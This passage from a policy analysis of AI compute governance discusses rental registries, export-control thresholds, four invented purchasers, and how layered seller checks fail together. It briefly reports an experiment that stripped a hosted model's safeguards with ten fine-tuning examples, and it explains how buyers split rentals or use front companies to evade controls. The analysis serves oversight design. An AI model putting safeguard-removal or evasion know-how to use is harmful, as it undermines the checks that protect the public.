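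The public evidence comes from much smaller training runs than the one in the example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and says it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with leading models. Training INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of the EU threshold. Google has trained much larger models across several data centers, but it owns the data centers and the fast network between them.

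The subsidiary's five-way training run is therefore plausible, although no customer is publicly known to have split a run across unrelated providers. The run could still be practical with poor connections. If they reduced the chips from 40 to 30 percent of full speed, it would take 111 days instead of 84. Some newer training methods are also easier to divide, because a site that generates attempts at a problem only has to receive the latest parameters and send back its answers.

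Whether the providers could recognize the run is disputed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an argument by Seferis and Fist that providers can detect split training runs, but points out that each provider would have to recognize training on its own chips, and the customer may have disguised that training as something else. Energy use may be a clue, because training includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer.

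This uncertainty is a serious problem for a register of training runs. It matters much less for export controls, because officials only need to find out that one company from a restricted country has all five rentals, not that the rentals are part of one job. A limit on each company's total TPP, wherever it rents, would fit this purpose better than a limit on linked data centers, but someone would have to add up the company's rentals from different sellers.

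### Reporting to a registry

The most direct solution is for providers to report large rentals to a government registry. A monthly report could give the renter's name and ultimate parent, the type of accelerators it used, the largest number it used at once, and the total hours. The registry would find five entries for the Singapore subsidiary and add them up to get 3,500 H100s.

Combining records only works if providers report rentals well below the limit that the registry enforces. If they had to report only rentals above 12 million TPP, none of the five would file anything. If they had to report every rental above 1.2 million TPP, or 75 H100s, the subsidiary could keep 3,500 H100s out of the registry only by splitting them into at least 47 rentals, each with its own paperwork and network connection. That would slow the training run and make it much more likely to attract attention. But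 the registry would also receive reports on many small companies with no connection to a restricted country.

The registry also has to recognize the same customer under different names. Banks and securities firms already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies, and its database can include a company's direct and ultimate parents. Providers could require the code from large customers, which would prevent mistakes from different spellings or translations. But a dishonest purchaser could set up five companies with five codes and leave out their common parent, so a shared identifier can help combine good ownership checks but can't replace them. Providers might also report the bank account used to pay the bill, because opening five accounts through unrelated companies is more work than inventing five names.

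### Exchanging records without a registry

Providers could instead compare customer lists using private set intersection, as Egan and Heim suggest. This would identify shared customers, but not whether any shared customer's total rentals exceeded the limit. The providers would need a further calculation to add the quantities, or an independent body to add them.

Competition law is an obstacle because the same information could help providers divide up customers or agree on prices. Egan and Heim were somewhat encouraged by a statement from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed exchange about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a customer's planned use of compute is more commercially sensitive than technical signs of an attack, so providers would be unwise to rely on that statement alone. Egan and Heim recommend official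 guidance, or legislation that protects the exchange.

US banks have such protection under section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Banks that register with FinCEN can share information about suspected money laundering with each other. FinCEN can also send banks the names of suspects on behalf of investigators, and the banks search their records and report any matches. A similar search would suit cloud providers when officials already suspect a company. It would reveal little about anyone else, but it would miss any company whose name the officials didn't have.

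A complete registry improves detection but puts confidentiality at much greater risk, because a leak would expose every developer's rentals at once. The government could reduce the harm by keeping names encrypted until a customer's combined total exceeded the limit, and by deleting old entries below it. These precautions would make it harder to investigate a company that split its purchases in a way the registry had missed.

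### Registries of chips

No complete registry of chip sales seems to exist, but the November rule creates a small part of one. Suppliers that use the exemption for US-headquartered recipients in Malaysia and the four other listed countries must report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

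These reports would help BIS notice a buyer that divides an order among several suppliers. They cover only certain shipments, though, and they don't have to list serial numbers, so officials could not use them to trace an individual chip through a resale.

The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers will have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. Officials could then compare the declared imports with suppliers' reports. If a supplier reported 800 H100s for a data center that declared only 400, someone would have to explain the difference. The power figures would help show whether the accelerators were running there.

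A chip registry alone would not reveal that one company was renting from five providers, because it would correctly show five different owners. The Diffusion Rule's allowance would not have revealed this either, because it added up shipments from all suppliers to each recipient, and each of the five data centers would have been a separate recipient. Finding a company that splits its rentals requires the providers' customer records, while finding one that splits its purchases requires the suppliers' sales records.

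### Lessons from bank reports

Banks have sent suspicious activity reports to a central agency, FinCEN, for decades, which gives some idea of what to expect. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in its 2023 fiscal year, and Egan and Heim cite a 2024 federal budget that allowed it 350 staff. That is about 13,000 reports per employee, or more than 50 every working day, so staff can study only a small share closely.

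The evidence on usefulness is mixed. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If both rates applied, about one alert in 600 would lead to an inquiry.

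This probably understates the value of the reports. The banks would benefit from lighter duties, and investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank that filed a report. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and estimated that 72 percent of their staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report that seems useless when it arrives may help years later, when investigators can connect it with another name.

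The estimate of $40.7 billion for US compliance in 2022 is a poor guide to the cost of a compute registry. Egan and Heim took it from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than writing reports. A registry would also deal with far fewer customers. If 5,000 companies worldwide rented more than 75 H100s and each appeared in one report a month, the registry would receive 60,000 reports a year, just over 1 percent of FinCEN's total.

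Even a small registry can produce too many false alarms. Developers often rent from several providers because no single one has enough chips or because they don't want to depend on one company. Flagging every customer with more than one provider would mostly catch these developers. Officials could focus on customers whose total compute across providers exceeds a limit and whose owners are unclear or come from a restricted country.

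Penalties also affect what providers report. Banks tend to report when in doubt because they can be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal, but usually not for reporting an honest customer. A compute registry could avoid some of this over-reporting by collecting routine figures on rentals above a fixed size, so that providers don't have to judge which customers are suspicious. Buyers will adapt too. Egan and Heim note that bank customers became more evasive after the 1985 penalty against the Bank of Boston. US law now makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was earned legally. A similar offense for compute would have to distinguish a company that split its rentals to avoid the registry from one that couldn't find 3,500 accelerators in one place.

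### When the threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the margin of error ran from about five to 14 months.

At the central estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in two years. A company with just under 12 million TPP could train it in about 48 days. If the compute needed halved every 14 months, it would fall about threefold over the two years, and if it halved every five months, it would fall almost 28-fold. A government that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability would have to lower its threshold by a similar factor.

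Even the central estimate is uncertain for any particular model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the improvement depended on the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier work suggested. Both studies concern training efficiency, so they don't measure how much a model gains from working longer on each answer.

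If the purpose is to register the few largest training runs, the threshold should probably rise. Egan and Heim expected the compute used for leading models to double every six to 12 months, which would bring more and more developers above a fixed threshold and fill the register with models that were no longer unusual. Lowering the threshold would add even more of these models, though they might be as capable as the ones that first worried the government.

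The 12 million TPP limit becomes outdated mainly because chips get faster. A company needed 758 H100s to exceed it but now needs only four of Nvidia's latest 72-chip racks (288 chips). If BIS never changes the limit, more small customers will cross it each year, while the computing power it allows will shrink relative to the largest clusters. BIS may want this if it aims to keep companies from restricted countries behind, but it will have to process more license applications.

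## Four purchasers followed through all three checks

The four purchasers below are invented. They all buy in December 2026, when the US rule on remote access is in force.

1. A robotics company with its headquarters in Shenzhen wants 2,000 H100s to train a model. A trading company in Osaka rents them from a Japanese cloud provider in its own name and passes on the logins. Two Japanese citizens own the trading company.
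2. A well-funded developer in Texas buys 20,000 B200s for its own cluster.
3. A criminal group uses forged passports to rent four H100s and open 30 accounts with a developer that sells access to a hosted model. It wants help with fraudulent messages and with breaking into company networks.
4. A software firm in Lyon with 12 employees buys one server with eight H100s. It downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and adapts it to its own work.

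| Purchaser | Supplier sees | Cloud provider sees | Model developer sees | What escapes them | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen company | A real data center in Japan, and perhaps the Osaka company's name on its customer list | 2,000 accelerators on one network, with payments and logins | Nothing, unless the company also uses a hosted model | Who is behind the Osaka company | The cloud provider, before or during the rental; the supplier, only before it ships |
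| Texas developer | 20,000 accelerators, their address and their power supply | Nothing | Everything, because the purchaser is the developer | How the cluster is used, except to the developer itself | The developer, at any time; the supplier, only before delivery |
| Criminal group | Nothing | A small account under a false name | The requests, and what the 30 accounts have in common | Real names, and whatever runs on the four rented chips | The developer, once it recognizes the requests; the cloud provider, probably only after a complaint |
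| Lyon firm | An ordinary sale of one server | Nothing | At most, one download among many | How the firm changes the model and what it then does with it | No seller; the original developer could only have withheld the weights |

### What decides each case

The Shenzhen company's 2,000 H100s total 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the US limit. National Law Review explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary, so renting in the Osaka company's name doesn't make the arrangement lawful. But the rule's customer check focuses on ownership, and an honest ownership chart would show only the two Japanese citizens. Unlike the Singapore subsidiary in the earlier example, the Osaka company has no Chinese parent to find, so nobody has to forge documents to hide one.

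The cloud provider therefore has to ask whose work the chips will do, then check the answer. At $5 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $7.2 million a month. A small trading company could hardly pay that from its own business, so its accounts and the source of its first payment should show that someone else is involved. The provider should ask before the rental starts, because in 90 days the chips, running at 40 percent of full speed, would complete about 98 percent of the training for a 70-billion-parameter model. The chip supplier doesn't receive the rental payments, and it may have shipped the chips before the Osaka company became a customer.

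With the Texas developer, the supplier can settle the export-control question quickly, because the buyer and its parent are American and the chips stay in the country. That leaves the register of large training runs. At 40 percent of full speed, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a week and 10²⁶ in about 64 days. The developer is the obvious company to report the run. The cloud provider's cell is empty, so an auditor who doubts the report has to compare it with the supplier's sales. The revoked executive order on large clusters would not have covered this one, because it has less than half the capacity that triggered reporting.

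The criminal group's four H100s cost about $14,400 a month, and their combined TPP is half a percent of the US limit. To the cloud provider, the group looks like any small start-up. The model developer also has many small customers, and Ansari contrasts their frequent, often automated requests with the long jobs of the few large companies that rent training clusters. Limits on each account don't help much. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 50 requests a minute, so 30 such accounts could send 1,500 a minute. The developer's advantage is that it sees what the group asks for and can compare the accounts, as Anthropic did with the distillation networks.

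Once the developer recognizes the group, it can close all 30 accounts within minutes. The group would still have its four accelerators, enough to run a downloaded model of 70 billion parameters. The cloud provider might learn of the problem only when a victim traced an attack to one of the provider's internet addresses.

The Lyon firm escapes all three checks even if each seller does its job perfectly. The supplier looks up the company, finds nothing wrong and correctly approves the sale. If the firm then trains the model on 10 million tokens of its own documents, the training takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 22 minutes on eight H100s at 40 percent of full speed. The EU's threshold is more than two million times higher. According to Gomes, European Commission guidelines give companies that modify a model a developer's duties only if the modification is significant.

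Removing a model's safeguards may take even less. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service, where the company could at least inspect the examples. The firm in Lyon has no host to do that. Renting the eight accelerators would change little, because the cloud provider would learn only the firm's name and hours of use.

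Most firms like this one are harmless, and a government would gain little by treating them all as suspects. If the firm sells a dangerous product, other laws may apply. Gomes mentions the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which can make companies liable for modified models they put into use. Liability can discourage carelessness in an identifiable firm with assets, but it would hardly deter the criminal group.

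The main check is therefore best done by the cloud provider for the Shenzhen company, by the developer itself for the Texas cluster, and by the seller of the hosted model for the criminal group. No seller can do it for the Lyon firm. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar division in AI products, where each company typically sees and controls only the components it manages.

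### Where purchasers go after a refusal

A purchaser that fails a check can try another seller, buy its own hardware or switch to chips that US law doesn't control. Chinese companies have already switched from buying chips to renting them abroad. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes an analyst's estimate that these companies now get roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power from overseas data centers.

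The November 2026 rule seems to be making them change their methods again. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese AI companies are exploring data centers in the United States and Europe, which they would use through local entities without obvious ties to China. The Shenzhen company used the same method elsewhere. In the United States, it would also avoid the new rule, which doesn't cover American data centers. The report's unnamed industry insiders consider such arrangements risky and expect clusters large enough to train new models to be hard to find. A company that needs 2,000 accelerators could probably use more data centers undetected than one that needs 50,000.

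There is less evidence that companies are moving to owned hardware. The same article reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but that they fall far short of demand. These clusters were built or under construction before the rule, so they show that the route is available but not that more companies have taken it because of the rule.

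The clearest response so far is a shift to Chinese chips. Mint's *China's AI race* (2026) reports that Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, and its headline puts that budget at $4.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance are also reviewing their plans. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) presents the shift as already under way, while Mint says the companies haven't decided on amounts and are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The two articles don't confirm each other, because both rely on the same Reuters report, which had four unnamed sources.

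The rule doesn't explain all of the change, some of which had begun earlier. DeepSeek was already training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources in the Hindustan Times article. The Chinese government had also been promoting domestic chips for years.

Supply limits how far companies can switch. If Chinese companies lost all the computing power they rent abroad, they would have to expand their remaining computing power by about 43 percent to replace it. Huawei planned to produce around 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, which Hindustan Times describes as far short of demand. Mint reports that China's leading foundry faces restrictions on expanding its output. Moonshot has warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment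 by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

The rule has therefore probably prevented some purchases and moved others. It's too early to say in what proportion, since the reports cover only the rule's first few weeks and mostly concern plans. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate both effects. Tencent may want to warn its investors about delays, while a Chinese chipmaker gains from talk of a boom in domestic orders. Mint reports that shares in Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs, rose 20 percent after the Reuters report.

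Other customers may suffer too. The Straits Times quotes an investment strategist who says at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. If a partner stops all deliveries while it decides what to ask buyers, a Malaysian hospital's order is delayed as well as ByteDance's.

Whether displacement counts as a failure depends on what the check is for. If the Shenzhen company switches to slower Huawei chips, US officials who want to keep it away from the best accelerators have largely succeeded. But officials who want to know about every large training run would not learn about this one, because no American company sells or rents out Huawei's chips. If the criminal group moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one, the developer has lost a bad customer, but the group's victims benefit only to the extent that the downloaded model is less useful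 to the group.

Gomes worries most about this loss of visibility. He argues that strict limits without a supervised alternative push people toward smugglers, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can audit them. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidized access to keep more users visible, though not those determined to hide. That seems right for a university or the Lyon firm, which might accept some monitoring for cheap computing. Such services would do nothing about the Shenzhen company, which the rule is meant to exclude.

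Gomes also cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people ignore bans, but it doesn't show that the bans made them switch tools.

### When a duty on one company lets another do less

Checks can also change how sellers behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a safety rule applies to only one of two companies in a chain. A general-purpose developer builds a model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist company then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. The two companies agree in advance how to divide the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

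In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to s₀, and the specialist raises it from there to s₁. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

- developer: ½s₁ − s₀²
- specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Both stop at 0.25, so the final product's safety level is 0.5 and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

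Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49. The two companies were already delivering 0.5, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.240, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer keeps 0.245 with no costs, which is more than it made before. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

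Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist will have this effect however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. The effect cannot occur if the required level is at or above what the companies would have reached anyway. They also simulated a developer with three specialists and products that differed in safety and performance. A rule for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while a rule for the developer alone made all three slightly safer.

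Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product is twice as safe as without any rule, and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked this result from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part until the rule made their promises credible.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the weak rule to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own controls because they know the restaurants will check. He cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

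The same thing could happen with customer checks. If only cloud providers had to examine their customers, a chip supplier might stop asking a data center about its tenants. That could do more damage than in the game, where the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. A cloud provider can't make up for a supplier that sells to smugglers, because the smuggled chips never reach the provider's data center.

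But the effect could be smaller for customer checks. In the game, safety brings in revenue, so both companies invest in it without being told to. Customer checks mostly reduce revenue by turning buyers away, and a seller that was doing almost nothing voluntarily has little to cut back. Nobody seems to have measured this among sellers of compute, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

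The November 2026 rule avoids the simplest form of the problem by giving duties to both the supplier and the data center operator. But it also lets the supplier meet much of its duty with the operator's records. A supplier could collect these records carefully without investigating anything itself, while the operator might assume that the supplier would have objected if anything were wrong. The January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China relies even more on the buyer's own checks.

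### Layers that fail together

No single check deals with all four purchasers, which is a good reason to have several. Gomes reaches a similar conclusion about open-weight models. He lists five threats and the hardware, software, institutional and legal measures against each, and finds that no one kind of measure covers them all. For example, he lists no software measure against sanctions evasion.

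Several checks can also be useful against the same purchaser. Suppose dishonest purchasers have to get past three sellers, each of which misses 20 percent of them. If the sellers' mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8 percent will get past all three. But if 15 percent have a forged document that fools anyone who relies on it, and all three sellers rely on it, at least 15 percent will get through. Adding a fourth or fifth seller that relies on the same document would not stop them.

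This can happen without forgery. If the Osaka company states that it will use the accelerators for its own business, the cloud provider's file and the supplier's file will match, but only because both record that statement.

Neumann and Singh give an example of an error that spreads in this way between AI components. An employee tells a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. An outside service classifies the message as a mental health crisis, the next components act on that classification, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Testing each component separately might not reveal the problem, because the later ones respond correctly to what they receive.

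Layers are more independent when they use different kinds of evidence. For the Shenzhen company, the cloud provider could check payments and logins, while the supplier compared the operator's customer list with the number of accelerators it had sold. An accurate ownership chart doesn't show who paid $7.2 million, and a false statement about end use doesn't change the number of chips. The Osaka company would have to prepare a separate deception for each check and keep them consistent.

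The criminal group could show the same forged passport to the cloud provider and the model developer. If both sellers send it to the same verification company, one good forgery may fool them both. If they use different companies, the forgery would have to pass two separate checks. But a single company could notice that the same face had appeared under several names, if its contracts and privacy law allowed it to compare customers. The developer's record of requests is a better second check than either arrangement, because it doesn't depend on the passport.

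Adding checks also means that more honest purchasers are wrongly refused. If each of three independent checks wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, about 14 percent will fail at least one. The Texas developer can pay lawyers to correct a mistake, but the Lyon firm might lose its only server order. A check that repeats earlier questions about the same documents will catch few additional dishonest purchasers, but every honest one will still have to fill in the forms.
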